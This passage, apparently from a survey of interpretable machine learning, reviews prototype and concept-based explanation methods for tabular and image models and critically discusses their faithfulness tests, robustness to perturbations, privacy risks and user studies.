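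ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used data on about 80 million customers of a retailer and selected the regular customers who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. Training a spending model on this selection together with the loyalty members gave smaller errors than training it on everyone. The selection contained about 1.5 million people, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. The researchers also showed the retailer's experts the 100 prototypes with the largest weights, and 83 of these customers had since joined the scheme. That is impressive, since only 9,878 regular customers were known to have joined in the previous year. It shows that the algorithm can find regular customers who resemble members, but the experts didn't use the prototypes to understand a model.

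A second application shows how easy it is to overinterpret prototypes. Gurumoorthy and colleagues took 40 American health questionnaires and measured how well each one's prototypes represented the others. Prototypes from the Early Childhood questionnaire represented the Income questionnaire best. The researchers conclude that early childhood "most affects" income, and cite a study of social mobility in support. But two questionnaires can have similar patterns of answers even if neither topic affects the other.

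### Prototypes for tree ensembles

Tan and colleagues use leaf similarity to select prototypes for a random forest. For a class with m rows, they look for a row whose m nearest neighbours mostly belong to the class, while the rows farther away mostly don't. If some members of the class are too far from this prototype, they split the class into two clusters and look for a prototype in each, repeating until every member has one nearby.

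The prototypes were tested by giving each new row the label of its nearest prototype and checking how often that label was correct. The results were compared with those from k-medoids, a standard clustering method that uses real rows as cluster centres, and set cover, which chooses rows whose surroundings together cover a class.

| Dataset | Tan and colleagues (best setting) | k-medoids | Set cover with forest similarity |
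|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 93% with 6 prototypes | 90% with 9 | 97% with 26 |
| Diabetes | 72% with 2 | 75% with 6 | 75% with 456 |
| Glass | 47% with 18 | 56% with 18 | 70% with 119 |

For diabetes, two prototypes scored within three or four points of much longer lists, and the set-cover list contains all but five of the 461 training rows. The method did badly on the glass data, which has six classes. Tan and colleagues don't report the forest's accuracy, so the table shows how well the prototypes classify but not how well they represent the forest.

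*A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) sets the number of prototypes automatically. Classifying cases by their nearest prototype was about as accurate as using the forest on every dataset except Compass. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of faithfulness, because with two possible labels, two classifiers that are both 75 per cent accurate can disagree on half of all cases if they err on different ones.

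### Concepts from rules and column masks

*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) applies TCAV, the test for concepts in image models, to TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Instead of photographs of striped things, the concept examples are rows that satisfy a rule such as "age < 25", and the counterexamples are rows that don't. The rest follows the image version, except that the score is the average of the directional derivatives rather than the share that are positive. Derivatives of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.1, whereas TCAV would give 0.67. The average reflects both the strength and the direction of an influence, so it can be negative.

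Karolczak and Stefanowski object that the user has to curate the positive and negative examples by hand. That is only partly fair, because the rule sorts the rows automatically. The user does have to think of the rule, though, so the method can't reveal a concept that nobody suspected.

If a table contains too few suitable rows, Pendyala and Choi generate more. Filling each column at random produced unreliable CAVs on Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. Random filling ignores the links between columns, so it can easily produce implausible rows, such as a teenager with a doctorate. A generative network trained on the real table avoided this problem, and the rows it generated gave scores with the same pattern as the real rows did.

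They first tested the method on artificial data in which the label depended only on whether two columns had opposite signs. The concept "first column positive, second negative" correctly scored positive for one label and negative for the other. Concepts based on irrelevant columns failed the statistical test. On Adult Income, they tried "age < 25", "female", "doctorate" and two countries of origin, and the scores followed the share of each group that earned less than $50,000. They take this as a sign that the scores reveal bias in the training data. But each of these concepts uses a single column, so an ordinary feature score might work as well. Only the artificial data tested combinations of columns, where a concept would offer more than a feature score.

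*TabCBM*, a concept bottleneck model for tables, can learn its own combinations of columns as concepts, with labels for some of the concepts or none. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) present it as the first method to define a high-level concept for tabular data. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises the definition as a non-linear function of a subset of correlated columns. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that TabCBM found known concepts in artificial data and that experts could correct its concepts to improve predictions.

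Karolczak and Stefanowski criticise TabCBM because it presents a concept as a mask, a weighted selection of columns. A mask that picks out income and debt is the same for a poor applicant with large debts as for a rich one with none. This criticism applies better to what the user sees than to what the model computes. A non-linear function of income and debt can distinguish the two applicants, but the mask doesn't show the user which of them has the concept.

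Two newer tools look for concepts in what a network has already learned. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a tabular network's internal features, then assigns a human-readable concept to each part. Its reported accuracy is comparable to that of networks that can't be interpreted. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) is an interactive program that finds neurons that respond strongly and selectively to a concept. The paper demonstrates it on TabPFN, a foundation model for tables.

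### A prototypical-parts network for medical records

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, adapt ProtoPNet's approach to patient records. Their network, MEDIC, first converts each numeric value into one of three ranges, much as doctors speak of low, normal and high results. During training a value can belong partly to several ranges. Its share of each range is proportional to

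exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the range and σ sets how gradually the ranges blend. With centres at 1, 2 and 4 and σ = 1, a value of 1.2 belongs 57 per cent to the first range, 42 per cent to the second and 1 per cent to the third. These shares change smoothly as the centres move, so training can adjust the centres. Afterwards, each value goes entirely to the range with the nearest centre, which puts the boundaries at 1.5 and 3.

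MEDIC then applies learned masks, each selecting a few ranges and categories to form a part of the patient's record. A small network turns each part into a list of numbers. MEDIC compares these lists with its prototypes, keeps the closest part for each prototype, and calculates the class from the distances with a linear layer. One training penalty keeps the masks short and another keeps the prototypes apart. At the end of training, MEDIC replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real patient's record and refits only the linear layer, as in ProtoPNet.

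The tests used public datasets on cirrhosis (312 patients), chronic kidney disease (158) and diabetes (768). Karolczak and Stefanowski report the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of ill and healthy people that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because a model that classified everyone in the diabetes data as healthy would be 65 per cent accurate, although its geometric mean would be zero.

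| Model | Cirrhosis | Kidney disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | 0.674 | 1.000 | 0.743 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

MEDIC seems to lose little or no performance compared with standard models. But its lead on cirrhosis is only half a point, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The kidney data is too easy to show which model is better, since even a single decision tree scores almost perfectly.

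MEDIC found 14 distinct prototypes for cirrhosis. One of them is a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43 with no enlarged liver and no spider-like blood vessels on the skin. Some learned boundaries are close to clinical ones. For example, MEDIC puts the cutoff for low albumin at 3.7 grams per decilitre, while the usual limit is 3.5. One of the boundaries for copper is negative, so no copper level can fall in the lowest range.

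Several prototypes also use the column N_Days, which counts the days from a patient's registration to death, a transplant or the end of the study. A doctor making a prediction would not have that number yet. All the models in the comparison had access to it, so it doesn't explain MEDIC's result, but the flaw is easy to notice because the prototypes' conditions are written out.

In the paper's worked example, MEDIC predicted death for a patient with an enlarged liver, but all five of the closest prototypes include "no enlarged liver" as a condition. The patient meets only one of the four conditions in the second-closest prototype, which has a similarity of 0.846. MEDIC measures similarity between the lists of numbers that its small network produces, and these can be close even if most of the conditions differ. A doctor would naturally read the prototype as a description of the patient, but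 most of this one is false for this patient.

### Are prototypes the missing piece?

In their position paper *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that explanations for tabular data rely too heavily on scores for single columns and neglect prototypes. They especially favour prototypical parts with bounded values, because a concept such as "luxury property" depends on the values as well as the columns. They describe such a property as a home of at least 250 square metres, within 2 kilometres of the centre and built in 2020 or later, a combination that a score for floor area can't express.

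A rule can also express a bounded concept such as "luxury property". Decision trees and rule lists consist of conditions with bounds, but Karolczak and Stefanowski exclude them from their framework, partly because rules cut the data into boxes with straight edges. Their own bounded parts are boxes of the same kind, so a home of 249 square metres falls outside "luxury property" just as it would fail a rule with the same bound. They also allow a concept to be a group of columns that means nothing to people, as long as the model uses it as a unit. This helps with auditing, since a part that combines an applicant's ID number with the time of day would reveal a faulty model, but it doesn't make the explanation easier to understand.

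Their second argument is that prototypes take less mental effort to understand. People hold only about seven items in mind at once, so a row with 500 columns overwhelms them, whereas a few related values can form a single unit. This is plausible for one short prototype, but in MEDIC's worked example the five closest prototypes contain 34 conditions between them, while the patient's whole record has only 15 values. Brevity is also not unique to prototypes, since developers can shorten a list of feature scores to the top five.

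Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a user study as evidence that people prefer examples, but it covered data such as images, text and audio. People may like examples of those because they can take them in quickly, which they can't do with a table row. Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the cognitive benefits are largely unproven in practice. Evidence for tables has to come from studies on tables, such as Hase and Bansal's test of whether people can predict a model's output, or from decision experiments with tabular tasks.

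The third argument is geometric. Feature scores show which columns matter, and counterfactuals, small changes that would alter the prediction, show where the model's decision boundary lies. Neither confirms that a case lies in a region where the model had training data, and a counterfactual might describe an implausible person, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose that prototypes fill this gap, because a case far from every prototype is probably unlike the training data.

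Distance from a whole exemplar gives only a crude warning of this kind. The farmer in the earlier example is far from both prototypes even though he is in the training data. An analyst could measure the distance to the nearest training row instead, without choosing prototypes. Prototypical parts are even less useful for this purpose, because a match depends only on the columns in the part. The ten-year-old with a PhD could perfectly match a part about income and debt. He could also match one part about age and another about education, because his age and his education level are each common on their own.

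Karolczak and Stefanowski also fault feature scores for changing when a developer encodes a column differently, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands. Prototypes chosen by ordinary distance have the same weakness, as the two loan candidates show. Karolczak and Stefanowski recognise the problem with distances and recommend deriving similarity from the model itself, as the tree methods do.

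Their case that prototypes deserve more research is therefore stronger than their case that prototypes already work better. One obstacle is that tabular data has no benchmark like CUB, which has labelled concepts to test a method against. They suggest building artificial tables in which exact ranges of values define each concept. Such tables could show whether a method recovers the right concepts, but not whether a loan officer would understand them.

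### When the prototype is somebody's record

Showing a real row as an exemplar discloses a person's data. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn of two attacks in particular, and consider healthcare and finance the most sensitive areas. In a membership inference attack, someone works out that a particular person's record was in the training data, which is trivial for anyone who recognises the row shown as an exemplar. In a linkage attack, someone matches the record with another source to identify the person or learn more about them. Removing the name may not help, because age, postcode and occupation together can identify many people.

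Criticisms are riskier than prototypes because MMD-critic selects them for being unusual. The only farmer in the table is easier to recognise than one of ten similar renters. Prototypical parts reveal less than whole rows, since they show ranges and leave out most columns. But they can still be risky. One of MEDIC's cirrhosis prototypes has nine conditions, and perhaps very few of the 312 patients in the dataset meet them all.

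Karolczak and Stefanowski propose artificial prototypes with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise, and small groups need the most noise relative to their size, so the prototypes for these groups would be the least accurate. Artificial prototypes also lose some of the appeal of exemplars, because a rejected applicant would no longer see a real earlier case. That loss is probably acceptable for a bank or hospital that shows explanations to outsiders, but an internal auditor who already has access to the records has less reason to accept it.

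## Tests of explanations that need no participants

In MEDIC's worked example, anyone can compare the patient's record with the second-closest prototype and see that most of the prototype's conditions are false for this patient. Such a mismatch is harder to notice in photographs, which don't come with written conditions, but a program can look for it by checking whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output, whether small changes to the input alter the explanation, whether the score really depends on the highlighted pixels, and whether a prototype matches the same body part in every photograph.

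Models that are interpretable by design can still give misleading explanations. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to test faithfulness. This is true of ProtoPNet's weighted sum of similarity scores, but the user sees pairs of pictures with boxes drawn on them, and these can mislead even if the sum is exact. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when leakage puts extra information into a value called "striped chest".

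### When similar patches don't look similar

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the network and the user agree on what looks alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this agreement in both directions with ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

They first looked for patches that the network treats as similar and people don't. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head that matched a head. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to increase

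average similarity at a new place − average similarity at the old place

Each colour value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. After such changes in one published example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the head, and the network still named the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 photographs per network, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a success if the algorithm could move at least one of the five. It succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photographs with a ResNet-18 as the underlying network and on 93.0 per cent with a ResNet-34.

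Such noise doesn't arise by chance. The weakness is also not specific to prototypes, since similar noise aimed at the label reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero. But the experiment shows that an attacker can falsify the explanation without changing the label, which would matter to an auditor who relies on explanations to find bias.

In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture, then replaced the compressed test photographs with the originals. The score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and the accuracy of the ResNet-18 version fell from 80.2 to 44.8 per cent. Only half the species' test photographs had changed, so accuracy on those must have fallen by about 71 points. The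 network had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of the species, but its explanations still showed matching bird parts. The same could happen in a medical dataset if one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease.

Compression is the easier of the two problems to fix. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training photographs, reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points in both cases. For compression, it was enough to give every training photograph an even chance of being compressed, whatever its species. The ResNet-18 version then reached 76.3 per cent on the original test photographs and 74.7 per cent on the test set in which only photographs of the 100 chosen species were compressed. Its similarity scores also became less erratic,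 although some of the problem remained.

This remedy works only for a cue the developer already suspects. PIP-Net requires two altered versions of a patch to share a prototype, which is a broader remedy but still covers only the alterations its developers chose.

Another response is to tell the user why two patches match. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier method that alters the hue, shape, texture, saturation or contrast of a photograph and records how each prototype's score changes. If a head prototype's score falls sharply when the hue changes, the match depended on colour. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that some matches remain unintelligible even with this information.

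### Does the box mark the right pixels?

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that enlarging ProtoPNet's map of 49 scores to draw a box ignores the network's architecture, which determines which pixels affect each score. The smooth result also leads non-experts to think the method has estimated every pixel's importance.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the enlarged maps by deletion. They blanked out each map's highest-ranked pixels, in steps of 0.1 per cent of the photograph up to 2 per cent, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. If a map is accurate, the score should fall sharply. They compared the enlarged maps with two kinds of heatmap that take the architecture into account. Smoothgrads averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the photograph. PRP (prototypical relevance propagation) traces the score back through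 the layers to the pixels.

The table shows their results for test photographs, converted to the average share of the similarity score that remained, so lower is better. All four models use a ResNet-50.

| Model | Photographs | Enlarged map | Smoothgrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds, cropped | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
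| ProtoTree | Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

Deleting the pixels that ProtoTree highlights on a bird therefore has almost no effect on the match with the prototype. The gap is smallest for the cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the picture, so even a poor map will overlap it.

Misplaced highlights can make a model look worse than it is. Using CUB's outlines of the birds, Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often the top 2 per cent of pixels missed the bird almost entirely. With enlarged maps, this happened for 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of the matching patches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures were 0.5 per cent. The green leaf that seemed to separate catbirds from terns in ProtoTree may therefore have been partly a display error. Misplaced highlights can also make a model look better than it is, which is more dangerous. Xu-Darme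 and colleagues cite a case in which ProtoPNet's imprecise boxes hid the network's reliance on an irrelevant mark in the images.

Replacing the enlarged map with PRP is a sensible fix that requires no retraining, but the prototype explanation then depends on a heatmap, the kind of explanation that prototypes were supposed to improve on.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, reversed the test. They left the box untouched and used an algorithm to alter the pixels outside it to lower the score of the best-matching prototype. If only the pixels inside the box mattered, the score would not have changed. In one of their examples, it fell by 75 per cent.

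A second measure is how far the box moves, calculated as one minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to the total area they cover. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67. A third measure counts how many prototypes of other species overtake the original one.

Of the four networks tested on CUB, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except box movement. TesNet was the least vulnerable. This variant compares a patch with a prototype by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring the distance between them. It stayed about as robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms, so they suspect that the projection makes it robust.

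Their remedy is to run each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and to penalise differences between the two similarity maps. Hiding random rectangles in the training photographs helps further. All four networks became more robust, ProtoPNet most of all, but the second pass made training about 40 per cent slower.

The algorithm searches for the most damaging change, so this benchmark shows that pixels outside the box can control the score, but not that they usually do. Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletions suggest that the area affecting the score in practice is fairly small. They deleted pixels from the prototypes' source photographs in PRP's order. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, the score fell by more than 80 per cent before 2 per cent of the picture was gone. For ProtoTree, it fell that far when around 7 per cent was gone.

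### One prototype, one body part

A prototype can also match different body parts in different photographs, such as a wing in one and a tail in the next. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measure this with CUB's body-part positions. For every test photograph of the prototype's species, they centre a fixed-size box on the prototype's best match and list the labelled parts inside it. Suppose there are 30 photographs, and the box contains the bill in 27, the throat in 20 and a wing in 3. The bill has the largest share, 0.9, so the prototype counts as consistent if the threshold is, say, 0.8. The consistency score is the share of prototypes that pass.

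A second score, for stability, is the average share of photographs in which the list of parts stays exactly the same after noise is added. The noise can be random or, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' attack, designed to disrupt the match.

Huang and colleagues concluded from these scores that existing prototype networks are not interpretable enough. They trace part of the problem to species that look alike. ProtoPNet's training pushes a chipping sparrow prototype to respond to a chipping sparrow's wing but not to a field sparrow's, even though the two are almost identical. Their own network reduces this pressure by letting each prototype contribute only to its own species' score. To address the misplaced boxes, they also add a training penalty when the pattern of similarities between cells in a late layer differs from the pattern in an early layer, because early layers preserve positions better.

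The new network beat earlier ones on accuracy and both scores, without part labels in training. Huang and colleagues also report that the scores rise with accuracy across prototype networks. But accuracy is not a substitute for consistency, as the retraining of ProtoQuant showed.

The consistency score has two weaknesses. First, it places its box using the same enlarged map that failed the deletion test, so it measures the location the map highlights, which may not be where the match comes from. Second, a bird's bill, eye, crown and throat are so close together that one box can contain several of them. A prototype could then pass even if it matches the eye in some photographs and the throat in others.

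### Recalculating the output from concepts

Kumar and Ahuja found that each new method for discovering concepts, such as ACE or CRAFT, came with its own test of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared the tests.

Many of these tests delete the most important concepts and check whether the prediction gets worse. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, while CRAFT sets the amount of the concept to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that neither step is certain to remove the concept completely or leave the others intact. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, and a network's behaviour on such inputs is unpredictable. Deleting pixels to test prototypes carries the same risk, so Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted no more than 2 per cent of the pixels.

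Other tests use a surrogate, a calculation that turns the explanation back into the model's output. ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT, rebuilds the network's activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own last layer. ConceptSHAP does the rebuilding with an additional trained neural network of about a million parameters. Users could not do either calculation in their heads, and neither test uses the importance scores that users see. Both tests check the result for only one class per image.

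Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), allows only a simple sum:

class score = sum over the concepts of (importance × amount in the image)

If "stripes" has an importance of 3 and an amount of 2, and "mane" has an importance of 1 and an amount of 1, the recalculated zebra score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. SURF compares such scores with the model's for every class. It then converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the recalculation gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability error is 0.2. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

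To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect one consisted of the weights of the network's last layer. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally its concepts as well. A sound test should give a higher error each time. The table gives the probability errors for a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects.

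| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importance | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importance and concepts | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's test can't detect random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's rates random concepts as far more faithful than the perfect explanation. A trained surrogate can apparently recover the label from almost any set of directions. If so, a good score reflects the surrogate's ability and is little evidence about the concepts. SURF's score of zero for the perfect explanation is less impressive because SURF uses the same formula as the last layer, but SURF is the only one that passes the rest of the check.

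Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Average error in class scores | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
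| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most methods learn the concepts for a class only from images of that class, so the recalculated scores are inaccurate for images of other classes. The exact accounting in MCD and HU-MCD also depends partly on a remainder that the user never sees and that SURF leaves out.

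CRAFT's errors are about the same as those of random concepts, yet the recalculation picks the model's top class nine times out of ten. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variation and weren't meant to be used as multipliers. These errors therefore confirm that a user can't work out the model's probabilities from CRAFT's explanation, but they aren't good evidence that the model ignores CRAFT's concepts.

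The ranking also depends on the task. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD matched 96.6 per cent of the attributes and the sparse autoencoder 81.9 per cent. On a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's recalculated ages were off by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

Adding concepts reliably helped only MCD and HU-MCD, and the gains soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

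SURF works only at the last layer, where the mapping to class scores is linear. Its results may not hold for earlier layers, particularly since concept activation vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers.

### ProtoScore

In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) combine nine measures of prototype quality into a single number, ProtoScore. It is meant for networks whose prototypes represent whole instances, and it needs a decoder to turn activations back into inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to ProtoPNet. Monke and colleagues designed it for images as well as time series, but their experiments use only time series.

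Seven of the criteria come from Co-12, a published list of twelve properties of good explanations. Monke and colleagues added input completeness and cohesion because the list does not cover how well prototypes represent the data. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 1. The table shows the score ranges for two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, with five versions of each, on recordings of normal and abnormal heartbeats.

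| Criterion | What the program measures | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often an input and its prototype get the same label | 0.69–0.88 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Consistency | Closeness of prototypes from repeated training runs | 0.28–0.46 | 0.37–0.60 |
| Continuity | Whether slight noise changes the assigned prototype | 0.97–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Contrastivity | Distance between different prototypes | 0.30–0.43 | 0.33–0.49 |
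| Covariate complexity | Whether prototypes fit their own cluster of data and no other | 0.65–0.69 | 0.50–0.74 |
| Compactness | Number of prototypes (fewer is better) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | Closeness of inputs to their prototypes | 0.60–0.69 | 0.43–0.66 |
| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near the centre | 0.57–0.80 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Cohesion | How clearly the clusters separate | 0.63–0.66 | 0.39–0.73 |
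| Total | Plain average | 0.65–0.68 | 0.56–0.64 |

MAP has the higher total score, but its whole lead comes from input completeness. Without that criterion, both methods average 0.66. The total can also hide a serious fault. In one MAP version, nearly a third of the heartbeats got a different label from their own prototype, yet it scored 0.65, higher than the 0.59 for an MSP version in which the labels always agreed. Monke and colleagues warn about this and suggest that users choose the criteria that matter for their application.

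Some of the formulas also depend on arbitrary choices. Consistency, continuity and confidence are all computed as exp(−average distance), with no correction for scale. An average distance of 0.4 gives a score of 0.67. If the network stored the same activations ten times larger and its later layers compensated, the predictions and prototypes would stay the same, but the score would fall to 0.02.

In a check with artificial data, Monke and colleagues added noise to 3 per cent of the data points, and correctness, continuity and confidence each fell by at most three points. The scores were expected to fall, but this is only weak evidence that they track the quality of an explanation. The best total in any of their experiments was 0.76.

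### Faithful but unreadable, readable but unfaithful

The explanation that gets a perfect score on SURF is useless to most people. For a ResNet-50, it consists of 2,048 unnamed last-layer weights for each class. Karolczak and Stefanowski make a similar point about feature scores for tabular data, which can be technically transparent but inaccessible to anyone who doesn't know the mathematical assumptions behind them.

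Concepts that people can easily tell apart can still reproduce a model's probabilities poorly. In Grobrügge and colleagues' study, participants could tell HU-MCD's concepts apart far better than those of rival methods, but the probabilities that SURF recalculates from such concepts differ from the model's by 0.384. Sparse autoencoders did better on that measure, but Kumar and Ahuja didn't test whether people could understand the autoencoders' concepts, and they recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of this.

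Users can still misunderstand an explanation that does well on several computational tests. A prototype might fall on the wing in every photograph, remain stable under noise and have an accurate box, while the user thinks the network responds to the wing's colour when it actually responds to the texture. For this kind of reason, Monke and colleagues left two of the Co-12 properties to user studies: coherence (agreement with what the user already knows) and context (fit with the user's needs and expertise).

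Monke and colleagues expect that automatic measures may one day replace human assessments. That seems premature, since HIVE, a set of tests with participants, found only a weak link between automatic scores and human results. Their more modest proposal, to use such measures to find faults before a user study, is easier to defend. Participants can't see which pixels produced a similarity score, so they may well be persuaded by a box that would fail a deletion test.

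## Can people recognise what a prototype or concept shows?

Researchers have tested in several ways whether people can tell what a prototype or concept shows, and each way measures something slightly different.

The most direct test is to have people name a concept in one or two words. Software then measures how close different people's answers are in meaning, so "beak" and "bill" count as similar. But people can agree on a name that is too vague to help. For example, everyone might write "bird" for a wing, a beak and a tail.

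In the intruder test, a random guess among five images is right 20 per cent of the time, and people can also pick the intruder without finding the intended concept. In a sample question from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Noticing either difference is enough to answer correctly, although the two imply different concepts.

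Other researchers ask participants to choose the better of two explanations. This ranks the methods without requiring people to agree on what "3 out of 5" means, but the preferred explanation can still be poor. Rating each explanation's usefulness separately avoids that problem. However, these ratings are opinions, and people may find an explanation useful because they have misread it.

### Good prototypes, poor matches

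Davoodi and colleagues compared six prototype networks using participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They preferred to have participants make choices rather than give ratings, partly because they considered the fine-grained ratings in HIVE unreliable. The networks included SPARROW, a version of ProtoPNet with extra training terms meant to keep each prototype distinct and narrow. They also included ACE as a baseline, treating its image segments as prototypes. The images came from CUB, a dataset of cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. To avoid ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles, they outlined the area where the heatmap exceeded 70 per cent.

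In the first task, participants saw prototypes from two methods and picked the better one. They had to imagine someone pointing at the outlined area and saying that this was, for example, a bird because of this part. Davoodi and colleagues collected judgments on 1,104 pairs, with three people judging each set. They then repeated the task with 1,304 new pairs and also let participants answer "both" or "none", which shows how many prototypes people found acceptable.

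Two further tasks used the same format but tested the match between a prototype and a new image. Participants saw the prototype beside the region it had matched and judged whether the two were conceptually similar. The table gives the share of cases in which participants selected each method.

| Method | Better prototype | Acceptable prototype | Better match | Acceptable match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
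| TesNet | 73% | 95% | 72% | 43% |
| ProtoTree | 64% | 90% | 52% | 35% |
| ProtoPNet | 52% | 66% | 64% | 40% |
| ProtoPool | 47% | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| SPARROW | 39% | 52% | 44% | 37% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38% | 60% | 46% | 35% |
| ACE | 38% | 53% | 23% | 31% |

TesNet came first in all four columns. It was also the least vulnerable network in Sacha and colleagues' tests of whether pixels outside the box control the score, so the human and computational results agree, at least for TesNet. SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet, which their developers designed as improvements on ProtoPNet, did worse than the original in every column.

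The results in the last column are the most damaging for prototype networks. Participants accepted fewer than half of every network's "this looks like that" matches, even though no attacker had altered the images. That includes TesNet, although participants accepted nearly all of its prototypes.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute this to how the networks learn. A network classifies correctly as long as the image is closer to the right class's prototype than to any other, even if the two don't look alike. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet on the cats and dogs with only one prototype per class, and it reached about 88 per cent accuracy even though the similarity between prototypes and matches was very low. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter but can make its comparisons less convincing.

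The high scores for prototypes also call for some caution, because participants couldn't know whether the network had used the outlined part. ProtoTree scored 90 per cent even though its enlarged heatmaps did badly in Xu-Darme and colleagues' deletion test.

In a final task, participants saw a photograph with its ten best-matching prototypes and guessed which class the network had chosen. Each prototype came with a confidence relative to the top match and a class number instead of a name. Davoodi and colleagues left out ProtoTree, whose tree didn't fit the format, and ACE, which isn't a classifier. Participants guessed correctly for 96 per cent of ProtoPNet's explanations, 93 per cent of TesNet's, 90 per cent of Deformable ProtoPNet's, 85 per cent of SPARROW's and 49 per cent of ProtoPool's.

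These scores don't show that people understood the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes are labelled 4, a participant can answer "4" without looking at the birds. The task also covered only images for which the ten prototypes alone reproduced the network's decision. On CUB, ten prototypes reproduced only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39 per cent. ProtoPool's prototypes also belong to several classes at once, which makes counting much harder.

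### Guessing the class from its prototypes

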